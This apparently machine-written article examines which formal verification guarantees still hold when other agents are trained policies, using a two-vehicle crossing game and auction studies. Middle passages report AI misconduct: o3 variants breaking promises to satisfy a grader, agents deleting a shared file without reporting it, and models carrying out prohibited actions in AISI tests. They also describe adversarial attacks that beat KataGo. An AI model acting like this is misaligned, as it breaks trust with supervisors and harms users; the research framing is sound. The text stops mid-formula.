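# Which Verification Guarantees Survive When the Other Agents Are Learned Policies

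## Games, strategies and what a guarantee says about the other agents

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a computer system meets a stated requirement. An engineer writes a model of the system and a specification of acceptable behaviour. A program or a person then proves that everything the model can do meets the specification. Designers of chips, communication protocols and flight software use the method because tests would miss too many cases.

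An agent is a component that makes its own choices, such as a robotaxi or a program that bids in auctions. Whether a robotaxi gets through a junction without a crash depends partly on the other vehicles, so an engineer proving something about the robotaxi has to decide what to assume about them. The engineer may assume that they follow a traffic rule, that they pursue their own interests competently, or nothing at all. Researchers developed most of these assumptions for hand-written programs or ideally rational players. Many of the other agents are now neural networks, which follow rules most of the time and pursue goals fairly well. Whether a proof still holds against them depends on exactly which of their behaviours it covers.

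### Model checking and temporal logic

*Rational Verification* (Wooldridge, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2016) calls model checking the most successful form of verification. A model checker takes a finite model of the system, made of states and the possible steps between them. A run is an infinite sequence of states that follows those steps. The check succeeds if every run that program P can produce satisfies the specification φ. If it fails, most model checkers return a run that violates φ.

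Specifications need a precise language. Amir Pnueli proposed linear temporal logic (LTL) for this in 1977. It adds a few operators about time to ordinary logic: X ("in the next state"), U ("until"), F ("eventually") and G ("always"). Take two vehicles at a one-lane crossing and let go₁ and go₂ mean that vehicle 1 or vehicle 2 drives on. The requirement that they never both go is then

G ¬(go₁ ∧ go₂).

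Checking an LTL formula takes time proportional to the model's size multiplied by 2 to the power of the formula's length, which is tolerable for short formulas.

"Never both go" is a safety property. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) gave the definitions that the field still uses. A property is a safety property if every run that violates it has a finite beginning after which no continuation can satisfy the property. For example, once two vehicles have collided, nothing they do later undoes the collision. A property is a liveness property if every finite beginning has some continuation that satisfies it. "Vehicle 1 eventually gets across", or F(go₁ ∧ ¬go₂), is a liveness property. An observer can detect a safety violation when it happens, but can't establish by watching that a waiting vehicle will wait for ever. Adding a deadline, such as "within sixty seconds", turns the requirement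 into a safety property. Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property.

### The crossing game

The two vehicles can be modeled as players in a version of the game of chicken. Each chooses "go" or "wait" at the same time, without seeing the other's choice. If one goes and the other waits, the one that goes earns 2 and the one that waits earns 1. If both wait, each earns 0, and if both go, each earns −10. The required property is "never both go".

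| Payoffs (vehicle 1, vehicle 2) | Vehicle 2 goes | Vehicle 2 waits |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle 1 goes | −10, −10 | 2, 1 |
| Vehicle 1 waits | 1, 2 | 0, 0 |

They may play once, or round after round, in which case each sees what the other did in earlier rounds.

Something close to this happened in Austin, Texas, in October 2026, when robotaxis from Waymo, Amazon's Zoox and Tesla met on a narrow street with parked cars on both sides and none could get past. The Waymo kept edging forward and the Tesla reversed and advanced several times, according to 快科技's *无人驾驶名场面！CyberCab、Zoox、Waymo三车堵在一条路上 谁也不让谁* (2026), a Chinese news report, which adds that the three companies' cars have no way to negotiate with one another over who goes first. This standoff matches the "both wait" cell of the table. The "both go" cell apparently has an example in KTVU's *Waymo standoff in San Francisco goes viral, company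 responds*, which describes a scene from December 2025 where the woman filming concluded that two Waymo cars had hit each other and were blocking a third Waymo.

A strategy is a rule that maps the history an agent has seen to its next action, or to a probability distribution over actions. Machine-learning researchers call this a policy. "Wait until the other vehicle has gone once, then go" is a strategy. If every agent has a strategy and none randomises, the strategies together determine a single run. If some randomise, the strategies determine a probability distribution over runs, and "the run satisfies φ" means that it does so with probability one, unless a theorem states a lower figure. Software for computing such probabilities is mature for simple models such as Markov chains, which are random processes without decision-makers. *Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification* (Andriushchenko,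 Bork and colleagues, 2024) describes tool support as still in its infancy for LTL properties and for games that also involve chance.

A winning strategy achieves its goal whatever the others do. Verification took this idea from games on graphs. According to *Games on Graphs* (Fijalkow, 2026), these games first appeared in the study of automata and logic. *From local to global determinacy in concurrent graph games* (2021) defines winning strategies for games with simultaneous moves, the kind needed here. In the crossing game, "always wait" is a winning strategy for "never both go". Vehicle 1 has no winning strategy for "vehicle 1 eventually gets across alone", because vehicle 2 can block it by going every time. Simultaneous moves also produce goals that no player can force or prevent, such as "exactly one goes" in a single play of the crossing game.

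If requiring a strategy to win against every opponent is too demanding, we can instead ask what sensible players would do. In *Non-Cooperative Games*, Nash (1951) defined an equilibrium as a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can earn more by changing strategy alone. He proved that every finite game has at least one equilibrium if players may randomise, and that a symmetric game like this one has an equilibrium in which both players use the same strategy.

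The crossing game has two equilibria that involve no randomness. In one, vehicle 1 goes and vehicle 2 waits. Vehicle 1's payoff would drop from 2 to 0 if it waited, and vehicle 2's would drop from 1 to −10 if it went, so neither gains by changing its action alone. In the other, the roles are reversed and the same reasoning applies. If both wait, either vehicle could earn 2 by going, and if both go, either could earn 1 by waiting, so these outcomes are not equilibria.

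For the symmetric equilibrium, let q be the probability that the other vehicle goes. Going then earns −10q + 2(1 − q) = 2 − 12q on average, and waiting earns q. Nash showed that a player in equilibrium uses an action only if no other action would earn more, so a vehicle that sometimes goes and sometimes waits must earn the same from both. Hence 2 − 12q = q, and q = 2/13, about 15%. When both vehicles play this way, both go in 4 plays out of 169 (2.4%), exactly one goes in 26%, and both wait in 72%. Each earns 2/13 on average, much less than the 1 that the yielding vehicle earns in the other two equilibria. If they repeat the game independently, a collision is more likely than not by the 29th round.

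So "never both go" holds in two of the equilibria and fails in the third. Nash called a game solvable if players can combine strategies from different equilibria and still be in equilibrium. The crossing game isn't solvable, because vehicle 1 plays "go" in one equilibrium and vehicle 2 plays it in another. If each vehicle plays its part in the equilibrium it prefers, both go and they crash. Examining one vehicle alone therefore can't show whether the pair is in equilibrium.

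### Why verifiers assumed rationality

Researchers brought rationality into verification despite such problems because classical model checking is too pessimistic about agents with goals. It treats each agent's choices as open and counts every run that some combination of choices could produce. In the crossing game, "never both go" fails under this method because the model contains a run in which both go. That result is correct but not very informative about drivers who prefer not to crash.

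Wooldridge and colleagues argue that some behaviours are possible in principle but will never occur in practice, because no rational choice leads to them. Their example is sniping on eBay, where auctions have deadlines and bidders have learned to hold back their bids until the last possible moment. A model that leaves out bidders' goals allows sniping along with every other pattern of bids, and gives no reason to expect it. They also argue that different people or companies own the agents in such a system and give them different goals, as with the Austin robotaxis and their three owners. No single specification therefore fits the whole system, and an agent is correct if it acts rationally towards its own goal. For these reasons they propose rational verification, which checks whether a property holds in the system's equilibria. *Rational verification and checking for Nash and subgame-perfect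 equilibria in graph games* (2023) makes a similar case, noting that multi-agent systems mix ordinary code with autonomous robots and human users, and that such mixtures are still hard to verify with standard techniques.

The eBay example shows only that thinking about goals helps to predict something people actually do. Rational verification also uses rationality to rule out behaviours, and mistakes there are more serious. Wrongly predicting sniping does an auction designer little harm, but if a behaviour is wrongly ruled out, such as a collision at the crossing, the finished proof offers no protection against it.

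### The covered set

All the guarantees in this field, whatever they assume, fit one scheme. Call the agent whose behaviour the engineer wants to guarantee agent i, and call every other agent a counterpart. A guarantee for agent i then has the form:

> for every counterpart strategy in a set B, the run satisfies φ.

B is the covered set. *Planning and Synthesis Under Assumptions* (Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2018) likewise defines an assumption about the environment, meaning everything outside the agent, as a non-empty set of environment strategies. The agent's strategy must reach its goal against every strategy in the set. The set must be non-empty because every agent strategy would reach every goal against an empty set.

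They also explain how an LTL formula defines such a set, which contains the strategies that make the formula true whatever the agent does. Vehicle 2 can keep the rule "vehicle 2 never goes twice in a row", G(go₂ → X ¬go₂), without any help, so the rule defines a proper covered set. "Vehicle 1 eventually goes" does not, because vehicle 1 may never go and vehicle 2 cannot force it to.

Suppose vehicle 1 goes in the round just after vehicle 2 has gone, and otherwise waits. If vehicle 2 keeps the rule, the two never go in the same round. If B also requires vehicle 2 to go at least once, vehicle 1 is certain to get across. If vehicle 2 can behave in any way at all, this strategy is unsafe because vehicle 2 might go twice in a row, and vehicle 1 can stay safe only by waiting forever.

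If B′ contains B, a strategy that secures φ against all of B′ also secures it against all of B. The guarantee for the larger set is therefore stronger, but it is also harder to obtain, because each added counterpart can only rule out some of agent i's strategies. For that reason, engineers rarely choose the largest set. *Dynamic Hierarchical Reactive Controller Synthesis* (2015) calls the demand to win against any adversarial environment too stringent for most applications.

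The other agents here are learned policies, which are strategies produced by training a neural network, with no proof that they are optimal for any goal. The network turns what the agent has observed into a probability for each action, and training adjusts the network's internal numbers, usually to increase the reward the agent earns in practice runs. The resulting policy depends on which other agents it met in those runs. Herger (2026), in *First Robotaxi Triell*, a blog post on the Austin standoff, observes that developers trained robotaxis to cope with erratic human drivers, and that the cars now meet other robotaxis, which are erratic in a different way.

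A guarantee carries over to a trained counterpart if that counterpart's policy lies in B. If the policy lies outside B, even narrowly, the guarantee gives no information. Suppose a trained vehicle 2 keeps the rule except that, after certain rare histories, it goes a second time with probability one in a thousand. Its policy is then outside B. It may still be nearly harmless, but showing this requires an argument, absent from the original proof, about how fast the damage grows with the deviation.

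Six covered sets account for most of the literature. The last column shows what each set allows in the crossing game, where q is again the probability that vehicle 2, the counterpart, goes.

| Covered set B | Counterpart strategies in it | In the crossing game |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | All strategies, hostile ones included | Any q from 0 to 1 |
| Rule-keepers | Those that keep a stated rule, as in an assume-guarantee contract | q = 0, if the rule is "vehicle 2 yields" |
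| Equilibrium players | Those that form part of a Nash equilibrium | q = 0, 2/13 or 1 |
| Undominated players | Admissible ones: no other strategy does at least as well against all opponents and better against some | Any q from 0 to 1 |
| Low-regret players | Those that earn almost as much as the best single action would have earned throughout | q near 1 if vehicle 1 always waits, near 0 if it always goes |
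| Players near a reference model | Those within a stated distance of a known strategy | q within δ of a known value |

"Everything" contains the other five sets, but those five do not form a nested sequence. A vehicle that always yields follows the rules perfectly, but it has high regret against another vehicle that always waits, because it forgoes 2 in every round. The undominated set excludes nobody at this crossing, because going is better against a vehicle that waits and waiting is better against one that goes. When the counterpart is a trained network, the choice of guarantee therefore depends on whether the network's policy lies in the set and whether anyone can check that it does, rather than on size alone.

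## How trained policies differ from rational players

After every possible history, a rational player chooses an action that serves its goal at least as well as any other, given the other players' strategies. A trained policy can depart from this in five ways. The table gives an example of each, with vehicle 2 as the counterpart.

| Departure | Example at the crossing |
|---|---|
| Small, frequent errors | Vehicle 2 should go in 15% of rounds and goes in 20% |
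| Rare, large errors | Vehicle 2 yields as it should, except after one odd sequence of moves that training almost never produced |
| A goal other than the one written down | Vehicle 2 pursues a reward in which crashes cost nothing |
| Biases unrelated to payoff | Vehicle 2 yields to every vehicle that isn't white |
| Change over time | Vehicle 2 yields until a software update, and goes from then on |

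Errors, different goals and biases in trained policies require different tests. Testers can find frequent errors by watching ordinary play, but they have to search for the situations that trigger rare ones. They can detect a different goal only in situations where it recommends a different action from the assumed goal. To detect a bias, they can change a detail that affects nobody's payoff and check whether the policy acts differently. They need to repeat all of these tests after each update to the policy.

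### What an average score can bound

Developers mostly judge a policy by its average reward. Qian, Storkey and He (2026), in *Rationality Measurement and Theory for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, turn such an average into a measure of rationality for agents that learn by trial and error. Let Q\*(s, a) be the total reward that an agent would collect on average if it took action a in situation s and acted optimally from then on. The value loss of action a is then

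max_b Q\*(s, b) − Q\*(s, a),

which is zero if a is perfectly rational. Qian and colleagues average this loss over the situations that the policy meets in use, and add it up over the steps of an episode. Nobody can observe that figure before release, so they also derive a bound on how far it can lie from the same average in training. They tested their predictions on two toy problems, a taxi on a grid and a walk along a cliff edge. Neither contains a second agent.

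If the average loss per round is r, losses of size c or more can occur in at most a fraction r/c of the rounds. Suppose vehicle 1 always goes. Each time vehicle 2 also goes, it earns −10 instead of 1, a loss of 11. If vehicle 2's average loss is 0.011, it goes in one round out of a thousand. Even at that rate, a crash becomes more likely than not by round 693 if the errors are independent.

The inference also depends on four conditions, each of which can fail in practice. Vehicle 2 has to keep meeting the same situations, its policy has to stay the same, the score has to record the payoffs in the verifier's table, and the errors have to lower vehicle 2's own payoff.

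### Small, frequent errors

Some errors don't lower the payoff of the agent that makes them. In the symmetric equilibrium of the crossing game, where each vehicle goes with probability 2/13, going and waiting earn the same average payoff, so vehicle 2 could go in 20% of rounds, or in all of them, without earning less. If it always goes and vehicle 1 doesn't adjust, crashes rise from 2.4% of rounds to 15%.

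Researchers have measured errors in second-price auctions that cost the bidder almost nothing. Each bidder submits one sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Bidding exactly what the item is worth to you is a dominant strategy, meaning that no other bid does better whatever your rivals do. A lower bid doesn't reduce the price you pay, and it loses you the item whenever a rival's bid falls between your bid and your value. A higher bid changes the result only when it wins you the item at a price above your value. A rational bidder therefore doesn't need to predict what its rivals will bid, which makes this perhaps the easiest test of rationality.

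Small underbids in a second-price auction reduce a bidder's expected profit only slightly. Suppose three bidders' values are each equally likely to fall anywhere between $0 and $49. A bidder with a value of $30 who bids $27 against two truthful rivals gives up about 10 cents of an expected profit of $3.75. But in 7% of these auctions, the item goes to a rival who values it less. A policy can therefore earn 97% of the possible profit and still violate a specification that the item must always go to the bidder who values it most.

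Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026), in *Engineering Simplicity*, ran this auction with language models as the bidders. A language model is also a trained policy, with the text it has received as its history and the text it produces as its action. The older models bid below their values, by an average of $3.30 for GPT-4o, $1.60 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 50 cents for Claude 3.5 Haiku and $5.30 for Gemma 3 27B. Some single bids were $10 to $20 off. The newer models, GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, missed their values by an average of 3 cents across all four under the standard wording of the rules.

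*LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (Shah, Zhu and colleagues, 2024, updated September 2026), by an overlapping team, had found much the same. It reports errors as a percentage of the average correct bid. In second-price auctions, GPT-4o's error was 8.7%, compared with about 5.6% for people in published experiments and 0.2% for GPT-5-mini. GPT-5-mini also bid almost exactly at equilibrium in first-price auctions, which have no dominant strategy and require each bidder to reason about the others. So models from 2024 and early 2025 underbid in simple auctions, but newer ones largely do not.

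GPT-5-mini still failed in the ascending auction, where the price rises in 50-cent steps and each bidder must answer "stay" or "exit" at every step. The model wrote out the best strategy but didn't complete the procedure in any run. A guarantee that assumes rational bidders also assumes that they answer at every step.

Outcome scores can hide errors of this sort completely. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, ran 30 second-price auctions with each of two small Llama models. In every auction, the item went to the bidder who valued it most. Llama 4 Scout's winning bid was exactly its value of 90 in all 30 auctions. Llama 3.1 8B's winning bid matched its value only once, and its bids ranged from 75 to 100. In the paper's example, the runner-up values the item at 65, so a bid of 75 still wins, but it would lose to a bid of 80.

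Auctions are also well known, and a model can draw on their textbook solutions. To remove that help, Nie, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models*, generated random payoff tables for two-player games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. They asked a model for both players' equilibrium strategies, then added up how much each player could gain by switching to its best reply. This sum is zero at equilibrium, and an answer counted as a success if the sum was less than a fifth of the gap between the largest and smallest payoffs in the table.

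Nie and colleagues tested Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, on 50 games each with two, three and five actions per player. Even counting the best of four attempts at each game, the model succeeded on only 34%, 18% and 2% of them, respectively. A crude rule that picks the action with the best worst case scored 72%, 74% and 28%. The model's errors are frequent, and they are not small. It did well on games it could recognise by name. The crossing game is a version of chicken, so a good result on it would be weak evidence of strategic ability.

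The limit isn't fixed. After training on solved games with two and three actions, the model succeeded on 61% of games with five. Nie and colleagues didn't test any of the leading models, and I'd expect—no benchmark here settles it—

that models which write out correct proofs about auctions would do much better.

### Rare, large errors

Suppose the odd sequence of moves that makes vehicle 2 go turns up once in a million training rounds. Vehicle 2 loses 11 each time, an average of 0.000011 per round, which no developer would notice. Then a company releases a fleet of robotaxis whose normal driving produces that sequence at every crossing. A million crash-free test rounds would have shown, with 95% confidence, that the crash probability was below about three in a million, but only against the same mix of opponents.

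The best-documented case comes from the board game Go. KataGo, a program far stronger than any human, learned by playing against itself. It combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) froze a 2022 version of KataGo and trained a second program, the adversary, to beat it. The adversary's network started with random weights and learned only from its own moves. When the adversary searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, whereas an ordinary program would assume that its opponent plays as it does. It trained first against early, weak versions of KataGo and then against stronger ones.

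The first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game. It used 0.13% of KataGo's training compute and won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. Wang and colleagues then added a rule to KataGo that blocked this strategy and trained a second adversary, which got KataGo to build a ring-shaped group of stones and captured the whole group. This adversary used less than 14% of KataGo's training compute. It won more than 97% of games when KataGo used enough search to be superhuman, and 72% when KataGo examined ten million positions per move.

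Neither adversary plays Go well, and human amateurs beat both. Human experts also learned the ring attack and used it, without a computer's help, against several superhuman programs.

KataGo was far from equilibrium. An ε-Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player can gain more than ε by changing strategy alone. When KataGo plays itself with colours assigned at random, each side wins half the time. A side that switched to the adversary's strategy would win 97% of games. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, that is a gain of 0.47 out of a possible 0.5, so KataGo against itself is an ε-Nash equilibrium only if ε is at least 0.47. Idealised forms of self-play provably converge to an exact equilibrium, but that guarantee did not hold for the network KataGo's self-play produced.

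Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. The first was one that KataGo's developer had used since December 2022, starting a small share of its practice games from positions typical of the ring attack. The resulting networks defended well against the original adversary, but new adversaries still beat them. One won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at a moderate level of search, using a trick unrelated to the ring attack in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason. Another won 56% against the May 2024 network at a high level of search, using a larger ring.

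For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated nine times between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. The final KataGo beat all the attackers it had trained against, but a new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the defender's compute, won 81% of games at moderate search. For the third defence, they replaced the network's architecture, but ring attacks worked on the new one too.

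The newest network in these experiments dates from May 2024, and a later one may have closed the gap. The defences worked against known attacks, which matters for verification because a tester who had used only those attacks would have passed every defended network.

Qian and colleagues' bound helps explain why good training results didn't protect KataGo. One part of the bound grows with the distance between the patterns of events in training and in use, multiplied by the square of the episode's length. The distance measures how far probability has to move to turn one pattern into the other. In a game, the opponent produces part of the pattern, so an unfamiliar opponent can increase the distance and make the bound too loose to be useful.

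### A goal other than the one written down

A guarantee can also fail when an agent makes no errors. Suppose the training simulator failed to register low-speed collisions, so that vehicle 2 received a payoff of 2 for going, whatever vehicle 1 did. Going was then its dominant strategy. If the vehicles it met in training always yielded, going was also the right choice under the verifier's payoffs, so vehicle 2 scored perfectly under both sets of payoffs. On the street, it crashes when it meets a vehicle 1 that expects it to yield. The outcome in which vehicle 1 goes and vehicle 2 waits is an equilibrium under the verifier's payoffs, but not under the payoffs vehicle 2 was trained on.

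A similar ambiguity arises with language models trained by reinforcement learning. An automatic grader scores their answers, and a model may learn to satisfy the grader instead of doing what its developers intended. As long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour, observers can't tell the two apart by watching the model. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) separated them by changing what the model believed.

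Researchers made two copies of each of several saved versions of OpenAI's o3, taken from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They trained one copy on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Both copies then faced a coding task in which they had to either break a promise to a supervisor or leave the task unfinished. With a late version of o3, the copy that believed the grader rewarded completion broke the promise 87% of the time, compared with 9% for the other copy. With an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

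Both copies came from the same model, so a difference in skill is unlikely to explain the 78-point gap. But the evidence comes from unreleased stages of an older model, and the run omitted safety training that might have narrowed the gap.

Cheating rates are available for current models, though they are a less direct sign of a wrong goal. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to report how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent told to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. A Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic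 AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), gives 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

Even the lowest of these rates is too high for a property that must always hold. If an agent had an independent 0.8% chance of cheating on each task, it would more likely than not have cheated at least once by its 87th task.

Error may explain some cheating, such as when an agent deletes a file because it misjudged who needed it, but it doesn't explain everything that Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) saw in its cybersecurity tests. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, raised concerns about prohibited actions and then carried them out. AISI counted an action as cheating if it went outside the permitted scope or if the rules explicitly prohibited it. AISI didn't prompt any model to cheat, but every model tried to, according to The Decoder's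 *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. AISI treats its rates as lower bounds because the automatic monitor that counted cases may have missed some.

### Biases unrelated to payoff

Random errors partly cancel out over many decisions, but a bias keeps pushing in the same direction, and every copy of a model shares it. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) found a strong bias in a simulated market. AI assistants shopped for customers, and other AI agents answered them and sent offers on behalf of restaurants or building contractors. The assistants had instructions to find the lowest-priced business that met all of the customer's requirements.

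The agents mostly took the first offer. They chose it 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the market, and often chose the third almost 0% of the time. Bansal and colleagues report a 10- to 30-fold advantage for speed over quality, although for GPT-4.1 in the contractor market it was only 4.5-fold (60% against 13.3%). A business in such a market gains more by answering faster than by improving what it sells.

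This behavior may not be irrational. If the competing offers were equally good, a rational assistant could also take the first one, since the customer would lose nothing. The average results are consistent with that explanation. When the search tool returned only the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the best possible outcome for customers.

But the same habit can hurt customers in other settings. With a more realistic search tool that returned a hundred businesses instead of three, customers' total benefit fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. A near-perfect score in the easier market would not have predicted these results. Bansal and colleagues suspect that poor early offers were part of the reason for the drop. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and the other two models from 2025, and GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so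 the figures may well be out of date.

Wording can have a similar effect. Zhu and colleagues rewrote the rules of their second-price auction so that the winner's payment appeared as a "price to win" set by the other bids, without changing the payoffs. Claude Sonnet 5, which had bid its exact value before, was now off by $8.70 on average. In 145 of its written plans, it had correctly derived the equilibrium of a first-price auction instead, where three bidders should each bid two-thirds of their value. GPT-5 bid correctly under both wordings. Claude Sonnet 5's failure matters because the model is much newer than those that underbid by habit, and it looked perfectly rational under the standard wording.

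GPT-4o had the opposite fault. Its bids barely responded to payoffs, staying between 82% and 88% of its value whether the winner paid the highest, second-highest or third-highest bid. With three bidders, the equilibrium bids in these auctions are two-thirds of the value, the value itself and twice the value, so GPT-4o bid too high in the first auction and too low in the other two. Some models of bounded rationality, such as quantal response, assume that players make errors less often when those errors reduce their payoff more. Neither fault fits that assumption well.

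### Change through retraining or learning during play

A proof about a policy does not apply to its successor. In the o3 experiment, the gap between the two copies grew from 16 points to 78 during one training run, so a test of the earlier version would have badly underestimated the gap in the later one. Replacing a model can change behaviour just as much. If a company in Albayaydh and Zhao's auction had switched from Llama 4 Scout to Llama 3.1 8B, its share of truthful winning bids would have fallen from 100% to 3.3%, but its records of who won would have looked the same.

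Verifying the old and new policies separately isn't always enough to cover an update. Suppose vehicle 1 relies on the rule that vehicle 2 never goes twice in a row. Under the old policy, vehicle 2 goes in every even-numbered round. Under the new one, it goes in the first round after the update, the third, and so on. Each policy satisfies the rule on its own, but if the update arrives after round 10, vehicle 2 goes in rounds 10 and 11. Vehicle 1 also goes in round 11, because vehicle 2 has just gone, and they crash. To cover updates, the set B has to include strategies that switch from one policy to another partway through.

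Learning during play is easier to fit into the definitions, because a strategy may already depend on the whole history. A learner is one more strategy, which B may or may not contain. Not every trained policy learns in this way. Shah and colleagues showed bidders the results of earlier auctions and found no meaningful improvement from one auction to the next. An agent that learns from its opponents also gives them a way to influence its later behavior. A high average score against opponents who never tried this doesn't limit how much others could influence it.

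## Guarantees that assume the other agents keep a stated rule

By assuming only that vehicle 2 keeps a rule, an engineer can often prove something about vehicle 1 without knowing vehicle 2's goal or how well it pursues that goal. Computer scientists developed this method, called assume-guarantee reasoning, to check large systems one part at a time. The parts were ordinary programs, which have no payoffs to maximise. According to *Symbolic construction of GR(1) contracts for synchronous systems with full information* (2015), Misra and Chandy introduced the method for safety properties of distributed systems, and Pnueli later expressed it in temporal logic.

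### One agent relies on another

The basic statement is a triple, ⟨A⟩ M ⟨G⟩, in which M is a component, A is an assumption about the rest of the system and G is a guarantee. The triple is true if every system that contains M and satisfies A also satisfies G. Engineers call the pair (A, G) a contract. *Abstraction and Learning for Infinite-State Compositional Verification* (2013) gives this definition along with the simplest proof rule, for two components M₁ and M₂. Let M₁ ∥ M₂ be the system in which both run together, and let "true" be the assumption that excludes nothing. Then:

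> if ⟨A⟩ M₁ ⟨G⟩ and ⟨true⟩ M₂ ⟨A⟩, then ⟨true⟩ M₁ ∥ M₂ ⟨G⟩.

The vehicle 1 described earlier, which goes only in the round just after vehicle 2 has gone, satisfies such a triple, where A is "vehicle 2 never goes twice in a row" and G is "the two never both go". The triple for vehicle 2 concerns vehicle 2 alone, so vehicle 2's maker can check it without seeing vehicle 1's program. Checking the triples separately is also much less work. If each program has a million states, a check of the pair may have to cover a trillion combinations, while each triple involves one program and a short rule.

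### Each agent relies on the other

In traffic, reliance usually runs both ways. The obvious rule for that case would be:

> if ⟨G₂⟩ M₁ ⟨G₁⟩ and ⟨G₁⟩ M₂ ⟨G₂⟩, then M₁ ∥ M₂ satisfies both G₁ and G₂.

As it stands, this rule is wrong. *Compositional Circular Assume-Guarantee Rules* gives a counterexample in which both components may do anything and both guarantees are the same. At the crossing, this means that the two vehicles drive without restrictions and G₁ and G₂ are both "never both go". Each premise then amounts to "if they never both go, they never both go", which is true even though the vehicles can still crash.

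For safety properties, the order of events in time breaks the circle. Suppose vehicle 1 goes in round 1, and after that goes exactly when vehicle 2 went in the round before. Vehicle 2 waits in round 1, and after that goes exactly when vehicle 1 went in the round before. The result is that they take turns. Let G₁ be "vehicle 1 goes only in odd-numbered rounds" and G₂ be "vehicle 2 goes only in even-numbered rounds". Neither vehicle counts rounds, so each keeps its rule only because the other does. The proof is by induction:

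- In round 1, vehicle 1 goes and vehicle 2 waits, so both rules hold.
- Suppose both rules have held through round n. If vehicle 1 goes in round n + 1, vehicle 2 must have gone in round n. Then n is even and n + 1 is odd, so vehicle 1 keeps its rule. The same argument with odd and even swapped covers vehicle 2.

Any violation of a safety property would have to show up in some particular round, and the induction excludes every round.

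The argument works because each vehicle keeps its rule for one round longer than the other has kept its own. Abadi and Lamport, in *Conjoining Specifications*, build this into the specification by requiring the guarantee G to remain true at least one step longer than the assumption A, rather than requiring only that A implies G. Each rule therefore has to concern the vehicle's own moves. Vehicle 1 can't use "never both go" as its rule, because it can't see vehicle 2's move until the round is over, so an error by vehicle 2 and the resulting crash would fall in the same round.

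Liveness properties don't allow the same induction. Suppose two vehicles each wait until the other has gone, and then go. Each satisfies "if the other eventually goes, this one eventually goes", so both premises are true, but both vehicles wait forever. A vehicle that hasn't gone by round n hasn't yet violated "eventually goes", so knowing that it has kept the rule so far gives the other vehicle no reason to go.

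Circular proofs of liveness are still possible if every dependency leads back to an earlier time. *The circular compositional proof*, a tutorial page for the model checker SMV, has an example from processor design. An instruction can't produce its result until its inputs arrive, and its inputs are the results of other instructions. The proof that inputs arrive at time t assumes only that results arrive up to time t − 1. That is enough because the instruction that produces the input was already in the processor by then. The two waiting vehicles have no such order, so someone would have to add one, for example by making vehicle 1 go first.

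### What a trained counterpart has to do

None of these proofs used payoffs. They cover every strategy that keeps A, whether or not it was learned. Vehicle 1's proof holds as long as vehicle 2 never goes twice in a row, even if vehicle 2 is biased against white cars, has a reward that ignores crashes and has a poor average score. A policy that plays well but breaks A is not covered. GPT-5-mini, for example, made accurate sealed bids but broke the ascending auction's rule that bidders must answer at every step.

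It is hard to establish that a neural network keeps a rule at all. In *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components*, Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu (2018) considered a car that must stop within three seconds of a red light. They split this requirement into two contracts: the camera software must report "red" whenever the light is red, and the brakes must stop the car within three seconds whenever the software reports "red". The camera software is a neural network, and nobody can check it on every possible image. Its contract therefore covers only regions around groups of known images, in which a solver has proved that the network always gives the same answer.

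Păsăreanu and colleagues tried the method on an experimental collision-avoidance system for drones. They proved 177 regions safe, 52 of them only against particular wrong answers. The contract no longer holds when an input falls outside these regions, so they propose a monitor that detects such inputs and switches the system to a safe action. The same kind of contract could cover another driver's policy, with situations in place of images and "wait" in place of "red". If no proof is available, engineers can put a shield between the network and its controls to block forbidden moves, or measure how often the network breaks the rule and use that rate instead.

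### After a breach

A single error can permanently stop the two vehicles from taking turns. If vehicle 2 goes by mistake in round 3, both vehicles go in that round and, because each repeats the other's last move, in every later round. If vehicle 2 instead misses its turn in round 4, both vehicles wait forever. Missing the turn breaks no rule, because G₂ only forbids vehicle 2 from going in odd-numbered rounds.

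In reactive synthesis, a program constructs the strategy from a specification, usually of the form A → G, which is false only if A holds and G fails. Once vehicle 2 has gone twice in a row, A is false for the rest of the run, so A → G is true whatever vehicle 1 does. The program may therefore produce a strategy in which vehicle 1 goes in every round from then on, and this strategy would meet the specification.

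A system can also bring about the breach. Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues (2014), in *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*, give this specification, in which r is a request and g is a grant:

(G F r ∧ G(r → X(¬r W g))) → G(r → X g).

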